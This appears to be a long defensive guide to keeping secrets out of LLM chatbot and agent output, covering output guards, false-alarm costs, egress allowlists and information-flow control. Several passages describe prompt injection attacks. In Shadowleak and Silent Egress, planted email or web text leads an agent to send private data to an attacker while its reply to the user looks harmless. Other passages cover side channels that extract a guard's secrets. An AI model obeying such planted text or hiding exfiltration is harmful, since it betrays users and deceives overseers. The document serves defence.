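How much a refusal reveals depends on how many values the secret could have. The shop's refund limit is probably a round number below a few hundred pounds, so confirming a guess is nearly as good as reading the rule. A random 128-bit key has too many possible values for anyone to guess, so an open refusal is safe as long as the guard reacts only to the whole key.

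If the guard blocks replies that contain a real customer's name but allows invented names, its refusals also reveal who the shop's customers are. The shop's rule for addresses avoids this problem because it blocks every address it doesn't recognise, real or invented, so a refusal shows only that the text looked like an address.

### Answering from a dummy prompt

Jiang and colleagues argue that the user should receive the same kind of reply whether or not the original one leaked. When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the reply and has the model answer the query again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. With this method, the assistant in the word-limit test repeated every guess, including those close to 100.

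The dummy prompt has the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. The researchers made it by asking the model to draft a system prompt for a general chatbot, then paraphrasing the draft by hand until its length matched. They know of no principled way to automate the paraphrasing.

When the guard finds a match, an operator could replace the real prompt with a dummy and have the model try again. The model then has nothing from the real prompt to leak, but the application also has to leave out any documents or customer records that contain the secret. An operator could instead keep the real prompt and tell the model to try again without the secret. That preserves more of the chatbot's usual behaviour, but the model can still read the secret and may leak it again.

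The drawback is that the answer ignores the operator's instructions, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returns and the guard flags the reply by mistake. Without the shop's policy in its prompt, the model might promise a refund the shop doesn't offer, which is worse than a refusal. The shop could reduce this risk by putting its public returns policy in the dummy prompt and leaving out only the confidential rules, though Jiang and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

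The replacement can also reveal that the guard found a match. If the shop's chatbot normally signs its replies with the shop's name, a missing name suggests a replacement, as does a reply that takes twice as long. For streamed replies, Jiang and colleagues propose checking the text as the model writes it, stopping at the first sign of a leak and continuing from that point with the dummy prompt. This is faster than starting again, but the user keeps any text already sent.

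### A filter that gave away its own list

A filter's reactions can reveal the text it blocks. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied filters that stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. They simulated one on three sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, and added 1,000 private keys to the text it blocked. They recovered about 90% of the keys through the model's replies, using an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries per key.

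The researchers had never trained the models on those keys, so the information came from the filter. The filter checked for them with a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that can test whether an item is on a list without storing the item. Hashing a guard's list protects it from someone who steals the file, but the guard's behaviour can still reveal what is on it.

GPT-Neo is far behind current models, and the researchers assumed an attacker who knew how the filter worked. But the problem also affected a commercial product, GitHub's Copilot. Debenedetti and colleagues inferred that Copilot's training data ended in October 2021 by watching which code it would not reproduce.

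The simulated filter replaced blocked text with something else instead of refusing openly. This failed to hide the match because text on the list could never appear in a reply. PromptKeeper avoids the problem by letting the second reply repeat a user's guess, whether right or wrong. An operator who uses a dummy prompt should therefore not filter the second reply for the same secret, provided the model no longer has access to that secret.

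The experiment also suggests that a guard's list should contain only secrets that the model can read. Adding every password in the company would let outsiders test guesses about secrets that the chatbot could never have leaked. A rule that blocks anything in the form of a private key can cover the rest without revealing which keys exist. For a random key on the list, the guard should react only to the whole value or a long random part of it, so that nobody can confirm the key in small pieces. Shorter fragments will then get through.

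Rate limits help against a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries. At 1,000 queries a day, 340,000 would take 340 days, and a shop that replaced its keys every three months would be safe from it. But an attacker with 100 accounts would finish in less than four days, so a limit on each account is weak if accounts are free. A rate limit is also nearly useless for protecting a secret like the word limit, because 181 guesses fit within the daily allowance.

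A better warning sign is the number of matches on each secret across all accounts, since the attacker learns from the guard's reactions. If that number rises, the operator can replace the key, which makes what the attacker has learned useless. The guard should only count matches, not compare each query with other people's. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that compared queries this way to protect an image classifier, its refusals revealed without error which of 2,000 images other users had submitted.

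### Why a blocked credential still needs replacing

If the guard blocks a reply that contains the shop's database key, the shop should still replace the key. The match shows that the model can read the key and will write it out, so other copies may already have leaked. An earlier reply may have contained an encoded copy that the guard missed, or a tool call may have sent the key somewhere the guard doesn't inspect. The shop can seldom rule out either possibility. If the guard finds a customer's own password, the shop can only tell the customer to change it.

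Removing a leaked key from public view does not disable it, as a leak at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows. A contractor had kept dozens of the agency's credentials, including administrator keys to three Amazon cloud accounts, in a public GitHub repository for six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that the repository went offline soon after the site and a security consultant alerted CISA in May, but that the cloud keys kept working for another 48 hours. According to the site, CISA had still not replaced leaked credentials for some of its other security systems a week after the first alert.

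In an account published in July, CISA attributed the delay to the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. It had no plan for a leak through GitHub or a cloud service and had to write one during the incident. It replaced every credential in the environments the contractor administered, not just the exposed ones. The exposure could have been much shorter. Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian, the company that reported the repository, told KrebsOnSecurity that nine automated warnings had gone unanswered.

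CISA says its logs show that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own environments. Yet Caturegli says he tested the cloud keys and confirmed they gave access to the three accounts. CISA may not have counted his test, but the conflict is a reason to revoke an exposed key even when a search of the logs finds no sign of use.

Replacing a key can interrupt the service. If the shop revokes its database key before the application has a new one, the chatbot can't look up orders. If the database accepts two keys at once, the shop can avoid most of the interruption by switching the application to the new key and then revoking the old one within minutes.

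Some operators may want the guard to revoke credentials automatically. This is easy for many of GitHub's own tokens, since anyone who has the text of one can revoke it through a public interface. But with automatic revocation, anyone who could get the shop's chatbot to write its database key could also shut down order lookups. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, suggests automating some containment and letting staff choose other actions by hand. The shop's guard could block the reply automatically and call a member of staff to revoke the key. Automatic revocation makes more sense for a key that could empty a bank account, because an outage is then the smaller risk.

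### Keeping the secret out of the guard's records

The guard's own records, like the application's log, can contain a copy of the secret. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs if the operator has turned them on. The operator can turn these logs off, but investigators may need them to work out what else leaked.

The everyday record can identify a secret without containing it. An entry might give the secret's name ("order database key, issued in March"), the conversation's number, the time, the route and the guard's response. If the guard matched a value only by its format, it can record a keyed hash (a hash computed with a secret key) so that staff can tell whether two alerts concern the same value. An ordinary hash is too weak for short values such as identity numbers.

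Alerts need the same care, since an email or chat message that contains the secret puts a copy on every recipient's devices. The application should also delete the blocked reply from the conversation's history. Otherwise the model will read the secret again on the next turn, even if the application has since removed the document it came from.

Investigators still need the original text to judge whether a match was real. Nelson and colleagues advise protecting incident records and limiting access to authorised staff, because the records can contain sensitive information. The shop could keep one encrypted copy, separate from its ordinary logs, and set a date for deleting it. The date matters most for personal data, because a customer's address stays sensitive, while a key is harmless once it has been revoked.

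### Order of action for a leaked credential

These steps follow GitHub's guide to security incidents, with additions from the other official guidance.

1. Decide quickly whether the leak is real. GitHub advises treating it as real if staff can't quickly rule it out.
2. Save the reply, the conversation and the relevant logs in a restricted place before cleaning anything up.
3. Revoke the credential, and take down any public copy.
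4. Search the logs of the service that the credential opens. MS-ISAC, which advises US state and local governments on security, recommends looking for logins from unusual addresses or at unusual times.
5. If someone has used the credential, look for ways they could get back in, such as new keys, accounts or email forwarding rules.
6. Replace any other credential that may have leaked, even if there is no proof. CISA (2025) also recommends searching code, scripts and configuration files for embedded credentials, which are hard to find and can give an intruder access for a long time.
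7. Notify the customers, partners and regulators that laws and contracts require.
8. Record what happened and remove the cause, for example by moving the key out of the model's context.

Saving evidence should not delay revocation for long, since copying a conversation takes only a few minutes. Nelson and colleagues warn that leaving a stolen key active to watch the intruder can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain wider access or break into other systems in the meantime. They advise consulting the legal department first. A decoy key lets staff watch an intruder with much less risk, because it opens nothing of value.

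## False alarms, thresholds and what they cost

When the guard flags a harmless reply, the system may block it, regenerate it needlessly or take up a staff member's time. If leaks are rare, most alarms are false even when the guard seldom makes a mistake, because it checks so many more harmless replies than leaks.

### Why rare leaks make a good guard look bad

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches network records for signs of a break-in. He started with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

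Axelsson then imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Several detectors whose published results he reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the 1 in 100,000 needed in his scenario.

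The same calculation works for an output guard. If a share $\pi$ of replies contain a leak, and the guard has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a chatbot service sends 1,000,000 replies a day and 100 of them contain a leak. The table shows what a guard with 98.1% recall would flag.

| False positive rate | Real leaks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
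|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 98 | 34,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Perfect recall would catch only two more real leaks a day and barely change the precision. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of replies that leak, which here is 1 in 10,000.

The figure of 100 leaks is an assumption, and the true number could change from day to day. If an attack caused 10,000 leaks in a day, the guard in the first row would have a precision of 23% with the same settings.

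### Three tools compared

The recall of 98.1% and false positive rate of 3.4% come from Gakh and Bahsi, who compared three complete open-source tools on their 11,000 extraction prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. They also combined scanners from two of the tools. The last two columns show their rates applied to the service above.

| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | Missed leaks a day | False alarms a day |
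|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% | 0.1 | 127,000 |
| Rebuff | 98.1% | 3.4% | 2 | 34,000 |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% | 16 | 0 |
| Gakh and Bahsi's combination | 98.1% | 1.6% | 2 | 16,000 |

Most of these scanners read the user's prompt, and only the canary checks in Rebuff, Vigil and the combination read the model's reply. The rates therefore mainly measure how well the tools recognise attempts, and a guard that compares replies with the secret could do much better or worse. Rebuff's figures also depend on two repairs that Gakh and Bahsi proposed to its canary check and error handling.

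Vigil may still raise false alarms, even though it raised none in the test. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ harmless samples is $(1-f)^n$. With a rate of 0.3% and 1,000 samples, that chance is about 5%, so the test can rule out only rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At 0.3%, Vigil would raise 3,000 false alarms a day and its precision would be under 3%. The upper limit is approximately $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless samples with no false alarms.

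*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that JBShield, a tool for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training, flagged none of the 1,000 harmless prompts in one collection but one of the 805 in another.

A detector's measured false alarm rate also depends on which harmless samples it is tested on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that detects when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. Despite a respectable AUC of 0.879, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one if 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

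Researchers often accept false positive rates that would be far too high for a busy service. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which presents a detector of leaks from a model's context, calls a 5% false positive rate "strict". At that rate, a million harmless replies would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

### What each false alarm costs

The first harm from a false alarm is a blocked or spoiled answer. If errors were independent, about 29% of harmless ten-reply conversations would lose at least one answer at a false positive rate of 3.4%, but only 1% would at a rate of 0.1%. Replacing an answer instead of blocking it can also lower answer quality, as it did with PromptKeeper. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a safety filter to Taiwan, reports from its developers' experience that false positives can make the service substantially worse for users and raise maintenance costs.

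Some users will respond to false alarms by looking for another tool. If a company's internal assistant keeps wrongly refusing to summarise a contract, an employee can paste the contract into a public chatbot instead, in which case the false alarms have caused a leak.

Reviewing 34,000 alarms a day at two minutes each would take about 1,130 hours, or the work of 142 people. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would take about five people.

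Reviewers also make mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* tested 12 staff of a security operations centre (SOC), which monitors an organisation's systems, on real alarms from their own workplace, and they judged 83% of cases correctly. If reviewers were equally accurate on the 34,000 false alarms and 98 real ones, they would dismiss about 17 leaks and wrongly confirm about 5,800 harmless replies as leaks. The study was small and its alarms were different, but the example shows that human review can't make up for a guard that raises so many false alarms.

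A language model can review alarms more cheaply, but it may dismiss real ones. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), models closed about 90% of false security alerts, cutting them from 33 a day to about three. They also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stage had detected. When the researchers let one model close alerts only when it was highly confident, it kept alerts for 6 of the 17 attacks it had previously dismissed, but it also left 4.6 more false alerts a day.

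The guard adds delay and uses computing time even when it raises no alarm, because it has to check every reply. The small model that Rahman and colleagues trained to judge possible credentials took about 0.2 seconds for each. At that speed, checking a million replies a day would take about 56 hours of graphics-card time daily, and whole replies would probably take longer than the short passages in that test. Exact matching takes almost no time or computing by comparison.

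### Alert burden in data-loss prevention

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) has published unusually detailed audits of data loss prevention (DLP) in daily use at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. TIGTA's *The First Phase of the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2019) describes a system that has checked outgoing email and web traffic since 2015. The system's first rules looked for nine-digit social security numbers. Staff found that nine-digit postal codes could match too, so they added exclusions for this kind of false alarm, as well as for particular websites.

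In two weeks of May 2018 the system flagged 1,561 incidents, about 112 a day, and a team analysed each one. TIGTA checked 56 of them and found that staff had handled them all correctly. Maintaining and expanding the system took more work than the IRS had expected, which helped delay the parts that cover stored data and data in use. The IRS had paid about $1.2 million for those parts but had not used them.

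The workload then grew. TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024) counts 95,491 incidents in outgoing data in 2023, about 262 a day, and another 349,000 from the two parts the IRS had since introduced. It doesn't report how many were false alarms. In 2020, the monitoring didn't stop a contractor from disclosing the stolen tax records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans.

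Faiz, Arshad and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting likelihood of legitimate data loss in email DLP*, studied incidents at a telecommunications company where experts often had to review alerts one at a time. Of the 8,117 incidents in their data, 852 (10.5%) were real losses, according to *Why Most DLP Alerts Go Uninvestigated*, an article by the vendor Prophet Security. Their model for identifying real losses classified about 95% of incidents correctly, but a program that called every incident harmless would have been right 89.5% of the time.

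Many alarms that staff call false are correct matches with an innocent explanation. The 21 security practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) called these alarms "benign triggers". An example would be a chatbot reply that gives a customer their own address, which a more accurate address detector would still flag.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network-security alerts from a US supercomputing centre, recorded from 2018 to 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though software handled some of them automatically from 2020. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attacks, and only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. The alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that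 period.

People eventually stop responding to a system that raises too many false alarms. Axelsson cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Alahmadi and colleagues report that in 2013 the American retailer Target ignored a correct alarm about software that was stealing its customers' card data. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the software automatically. According to the researchers, most security teams avoid automatic responses because they have seen so many false alarms. If an operator leaves an output guard in log-only mode, it can likewise detect a leak that nobody acts on.

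### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more leaks and raises more false alarms. To choose between thresholds, an operator can estimate what each kind of error costs and pick the threshold with the lowest expected total:

$$\text{cost} = L(1-r)\,c_{\text{miss}} + H f\,c_{\text{false}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of leaks, $H$ is the number of harmless replies, and $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{false}}$ are the costs of one missed leak and one false alarm.

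Gakh and Bahsi measured one of Vigil's scanners, a trained classifier, at two thresholds. At 0.999, its recall was 96.8% and its false positive rate was 1.4%. At 0.98, these rose to 98.6% and 5.0%. The table shows the daily cost for three kinds of secret if an output guard had the same rates on the million replies with 100 leaks, and each false alarm cost 10p in lost goodwill and repeated questions.

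| Cost of one missed leak | No guard | Threshold 0.999 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | **£500** | £1,416 | £5,007 |
| £200 | £20,000 | **£2,040** | £5,280 |
| £5,000 | £500,000 | £17,400 | **£12,000** |

The guard isn't worth having for the £5 secret. It pays for itself only when a missed leak costs more than about £14.50, the cost of 145 false alarms. The lower threshold catches 1.8 more leaks a day but adds 36,000 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed leak costs more than £2,000.

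At the higher threshold, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, but the guard still saves money on the £200 secret because a blocked reply costs so little. If a person had to review each alarm at a cost of £1, the guard would save money only when a missed leak cost more than about £145. Low precision is therefore much easier to tolerate when the response to an alarm is automatic and mild.

These results depend on rough estimates. If there were ten leaks a day instead of 100, both break-even points would be ten times higher. An operator should repeat the calculation with a range of costs and leak rates, and separately for each kind of secret. Exact matching for a random key doesn't require a compromise between false alarms and missed leaks.

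If the detector gives a reliable probability $p$ that a reply contains a leak, the same reasoning leads to a simple rule. The guard should block the reply when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If wrongly blocking a reply costs 10p and missing a leak costs £200, the system should block any reply with more than a 0.05% probability of containing a leak. But many detectors' scores aren't probabilities, so the operator would first have to check how often replies with a given score contain leaks.

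A combined score such as F1 can't replace this calculation. Gakh and Bahsi point out that a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 95.6% on their data, because it contained 11 attacks for every harmless prompt. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting precision and recall separately, since a false block and a missed leak have different consequences. It also warns against treating results from deliberately difficult test cases as rates for ordinary traffic.

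### Combining detectors

An operator with two detectors can block a reply when either one flags it ("any") or only when both do ("all"). Suppose each has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that their errors are independent. On the same million replies:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
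| Any | 99% | 1.99% | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| All | 81% | 0.01% | 100 | 45% |

The "all" rule has far fewer false alarms but misses 19 leaks a day instead of 10. It can also save computing, since a slow detector only needs to check the replies a fast one has flagged, which here would be about 10,000 instead of a million.

Real detectors are seldom independent. Two detectors that both react to mentions of refunds will tend to flag the same harmless replies, so requiring both to flag a reply will remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

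Rebuff uses the "any" rule, raising an alarm if any one of its checks does, so false alarms from the different checks add up. Of the 1,000 harmless prompts, its language-model judge flagged 21 and its comparison with known attacks flagged 7. The whole tool flagged 34, so at least 6 false alarms came from another source, apparently the repaired canary check.

Vigil mixes the two rules. Its classifier and its comparison with known attacks must both flag an input to raise an alarm, but either of its other two checks can raise one alone. Alone, the classifier had a false positive rate of 5% and the comparison 1%, while the whole tool had no false positives in the test. The tool's recall was 83.8%, slightly below the comparison's own recall of about 86%. Gakh and Bahsi argue that the classifier and the comparison are a poor pairing, because the classifier can recognise new kinds of attack but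 its result doesn't count unless the comparison also flags them.

Their own combination raises an alarm if any of three fairly precise checks is triggered, or if the classifier and the language-model judge both flag the text. It matched Rebuff's recall with about half the false alarms, but it requires two models. The shop could check its output in the same way, blocking a reply immediately if it contains an exact match on a key, but blocking a suspected paraphrase only if an embedding check and a judge agree.

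An operator can also combine alarms over time. *Risk-based alerting* adds up evidence about a user or machine and alerts staff only when the total is high. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites security teams that report large improvements, including an 80% cut in alerts at one of them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Combining alarms suits decisions such as suspending an account, but not deciding whether to send a reply, because the first leak may be the only one that matters.

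### From logging to blocking

An operator can avoid many false alarms by introducing each new rule in stages:

1. Run the rule on stored replies, with dummy secrets planted in some of them, and choose a threshold.
2. Log its matches on live traffic while the older rules continue to block. Staff read the flagged replies and add exceptions for benign triggers.
3. Block matches in a small share of conversations, such as 5%, and compare complaints and repeated questions with the rest.
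4. Extend blocking to every conversation, and test the rule again whenever the model, the system prompt or the documents change.

Measuring false alarms in the logging stage takes little work, because staff only have to read the replies that the rule flags. A service with a million replies a day would produce 30,000 in about 43 minutes, but it should log for at least a week to cover different times and topics. A service with 1,000 replies a day would need a month to produce 30,000. Logging can't measure recall for either service, so the first stage needs planted secrets.

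Not every rule should go through all four stages. A rule that matches a long random key exactly can start blocking as soon as a quick test shows that it works, since waiting would leave the key exposed for little benefit. For other rules, the operator should set a date and a maximum false positive rate in advance, so that no rule stays in log-only mode just because nobody made a decision.

The IRS added its rules one kind of data at a time, starting with social security numbers and then adding password-related terms and other taxpayer numbers. It tested a rule for credit card numbers in 2017 and started using it for blocking in August 2018. For data in use, the IRS warns employees who are about to send something sensitive, which is a useful step between logging and blocking. A company could do the same with an internal assistant that drafts emails, because the employee can check the draft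 before it leaves. A warning would be useless in the shop's public chatbot, because the person reading it would be the one who shouldn't receive the secret.

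## Restricting where output can go

An output guard can only stop a secret it recognises. Egress filtering limits which outside destinations a system can send data to, and how much it can send, so it can stop a leak that no detector could read. If someone gets the shop's software to encrypt its customer list, the result looks like random text to a content check, but the list still can't reach a server the software can't contact. However, egress filtering doesn't check content, so a secret can still leave for any permitted destination.

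The shop's chatbot only replies to customers, so there is little to restrict. Suppose the shop also gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming email, looks up orders and books couriers. This assistant reads text written by strangers, has access to private records and can contact outside services.

### Lists, proxies and name lookups

An allowlist permits traffic to named domains and blocks everything else. The assistant needs access to perhaps two domains, the courier's booking service and the shop's email provider. A list of forbidden domains protects much less, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

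Something outside the model has to enforce the list of permitted destinations. This is usually an outbound proxy, a server that all the application's web traffic must pass through, while a firewall blocks all other outbound traffic. The proxy compares each destination with the list, and should check again whenever a permitted site redirects a request elsewhere. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can normally read the domain but not the data. To inspect the data, the operator must let the proxy decrypt each request and encrypt it again.

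Domain name lookups can leak data even if the proxy would block the connection that follows. Before contacting a domain, a computer looks up its numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). The query can reach a server chosen by the domain's owner, and the name in the query can carry data. The operator can prevent this by letting the application look up only names on the list.

A company can apply these controls only to traffic that crosses its own network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a demonstration of an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool while it was connected to a Gmail account. A planted email led the tool to send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from the AI service's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it on its own machines or network. Anyone who uses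 a hosted assistant depends on the vendor's egress controls.

### Links, images and tool calls

An application can prevent leaks through images and links by never loading images automatically and by removing links or showing them as plain text. Amazon fixed a leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

Most companies want some links to work. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes an assistant that removes all web addresses until an administrator adds trusted ones. The security firm PromptArmor explains that the software replaces an untrusted address with a placeholder, so the browser never makes the request that would leak the data. A website can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. This policy can block an image that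 the address filter missed.

The workplace search company Glean sorts untrusted links by origin. Some appear nowhere in the conversation or in any tool's output, so the model must have generated them. Others are real but came from a source the company hasn't trusted. This distinction is useful because a link that carries stolen data is usually new, since the attacker couldn't have written the full address without knowing the secret. Allowing only addresses that appear in full in a trusted source would stop most such links, but it would also block legitimate links that the model builds, such as a search for an order number.

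Tool calls need fixed formats for the same reason that replies need the templates described earlier. The shop's assistant could book a courier by supplying only an order number, a collection date and one of three delivery services, and the application would add the customer's address. The format should have no free-text "notes" field. Even an eight-digit order number can carry about 26 bits of information, so the application should check that the order exists.

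The application can ask a person to approve some actions before it takes them. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that its agents would require confirmation before several standard actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) argues against requiring approval for every network request, because that would remove much of the benefit of automation and users usually can't tell whether a request is legitimate. Approval works better for rare actions with obvious consequences, and only if the screen shows the real destination and data instead of the model's description of them.

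### What volume limits protect

A volume limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. The table shows how long different kinds of data would take to leave under a limit of one megabyte a day.

| Data | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A random key | 16 bytes | At once |
| A 1,000-word system prompt | About 6 kilobytes | At once |
| 10,000 customer records of 200 bytes | 2 megabytes | 2 days |
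| A million such records | 200 megabytes | 200 days |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | About 2,700 years |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Sending out that much data at a megabyte a day would take a million days.

The same daily allowance could carry 62,500 keys of 16 bytes each. To make leaking a single key take a year, the operator would have to limit output to about a third of a bit a day, too little to send anything useful. Volume limits therefore protect model weights and other bulk data, but not credentials.

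The limit also can't be lower than the system's legitimate output. A service that sends a million replies a day, at 2,000 bytes each, needs a limit of at least two gigabytes a day. If an attacker could use all of that, a terabyte of model weights would take 500 days to send out. If the attacker could hide data in only 1% of each reply without anyone noticing, it would take about 137 years. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut either time to a quarter.

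The limit on output has to apply to the total data leaving the machines that hold the model's weights. If each user had a separate limit of one megabyte a day, an attacker with 1,000 accounts could take a terabyte in under three years.

### Silent Egress

Lan and colleagues tested an agent that could contact any address. It ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had a secret in its context. In each run, a user asked the agent to summarise a web page containing planted instructions to send the secret to the researchers' server. The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page, had the agent reach the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

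The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those runs, its final reply to the user looked harmless, so a guard that checked only the reply would have missed the leak. In 120 runs on ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent sent something in 77% of runs when it split the secret, compared with 99% when it sent the secret whole. By the paper's measure, the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26% of runs, down from 97%. The exact figure of 26% is doubtful, because the paper reports a lower rate for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition.

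The researchers then tested defences on one of the easiest attacks, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web text | 67% |
| Tags and instruction together | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 0% |
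| Filter for random-looking values in the address | 0% |

The allowlist gave the clearest result. The agent tried to send the secret in every run, and the list blocked it every time. But the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly outside the list, so the test shows that the list worked as designed, not how well it would stop an attacker who tried to send data through a permitted domain. The filter for suspicious addresses was also tested on an easy case, because it blocked certain words and the server addresses printed in the paper contain one of them.

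The last two results are harder to accept. The agent reportedly never tried to send anything when the filter for random-looking values was on, but tried every time without a defence. A filter that acts after the model has written a request shouldn't change how often the model tries. The researchers suggest that the model avoids such values when monitoring is active, but their description of the filter doesn't mention telling the model about it. These results are therefore weak evidence for content inspection.

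A result of zero in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Lan and colleagues made the test easy for the attacker by giving the agent only minimal instructions. They expect models that follow instructions better to be at least as vulnerable. However, they tested only one small model, and the companies that build larger models now train them to resist planted instructions.

### Information-flow control

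An allowlist applies the same rules to all data. Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity and enforces fixed rules about where data with each label may go, so the shop's assistant could send an address to the courier but not to a supplier.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system of this kind for personal assistants that handle email and shared documents. FlowSeal was designed to address a weakness in defences that rely on the model's judgement. If the model has to notice that a request concerns private data, an attacker can make the disclosure look like ordinary shared work, so that the model never starts the privacy check.

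FlowSeal works in three stages:

1. **Labelling.** Each private record gets a label showing its owner and who may receive it. The labels come from existing information, such as an email's sender or a document's access list, and not from the model's opinion of what is sensitive.
2. **Tracking.** When the agent reads a record, software outside the model notes it. Anything the agent then writes inherits the labels of its sources, so a summary of two people's records needs permission from both.
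3. **Checking at release.** Software intercepts every tool call that would write or share something. It lets text through to trusted recipients and blocks it for forbidden ones. For anyone else, it compares the text with the protected records.

The release rule permits content $c$ to go to destination $d$ only if

$$\ell(c) \sqsubseteq \ell(d) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{declassify}(c,d) = \text{SAFE}$$

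Here $\ell$ is the label and $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no more sensitive than". The first condition is a fixed comparison. The second uses a separate language model, which receives only the protected records and the proposed text and outputs one word.

Shim and colleagues ran 105 simulated scenarios three times each, comparing FlowSeal mainly with a long prompt that made the agent follow a strict consent procedure. Their three new attacks extracted 44% to 76% of the sensitive items from an agent with that prompt, and 0.5% to 2.3% from one with FlowSeal. In a smaller test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack extracted 35% of the items from an agent with another model-based defence, and none from one with FlowSeal.

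They also changed one part of FlowSeal at a time and measured leaks under one of the attacks:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict consent prompt only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without its instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checking model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
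| Checking model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |

When the labels are used without a model's judgement, as in the last row, everything the agent writes after reading a private record counts as sensitive, so it can't send even a harmless reply to a recipient who isn't on the trusted list. FlowSeal avoids this only by using a language model to check whether the text reveals anything. The researchers' proof that private records can't reach the wrong recipient therefore doesn't cover mistakes by that model. The checking model never sees the conversation, so an attacker has much less influence over it than over the agent, but it can still miss a paraphrase.

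The full FlowSeal system completed nearly as many harmless tasks as the best of the five defences it was compared with, which completed 75.9%. But in scenarios where the owner would consent if asked, it delivered the requested records only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. The researchers attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. The extra checks also made each run 37% slower and about 18% more expensive than a run with no defence.

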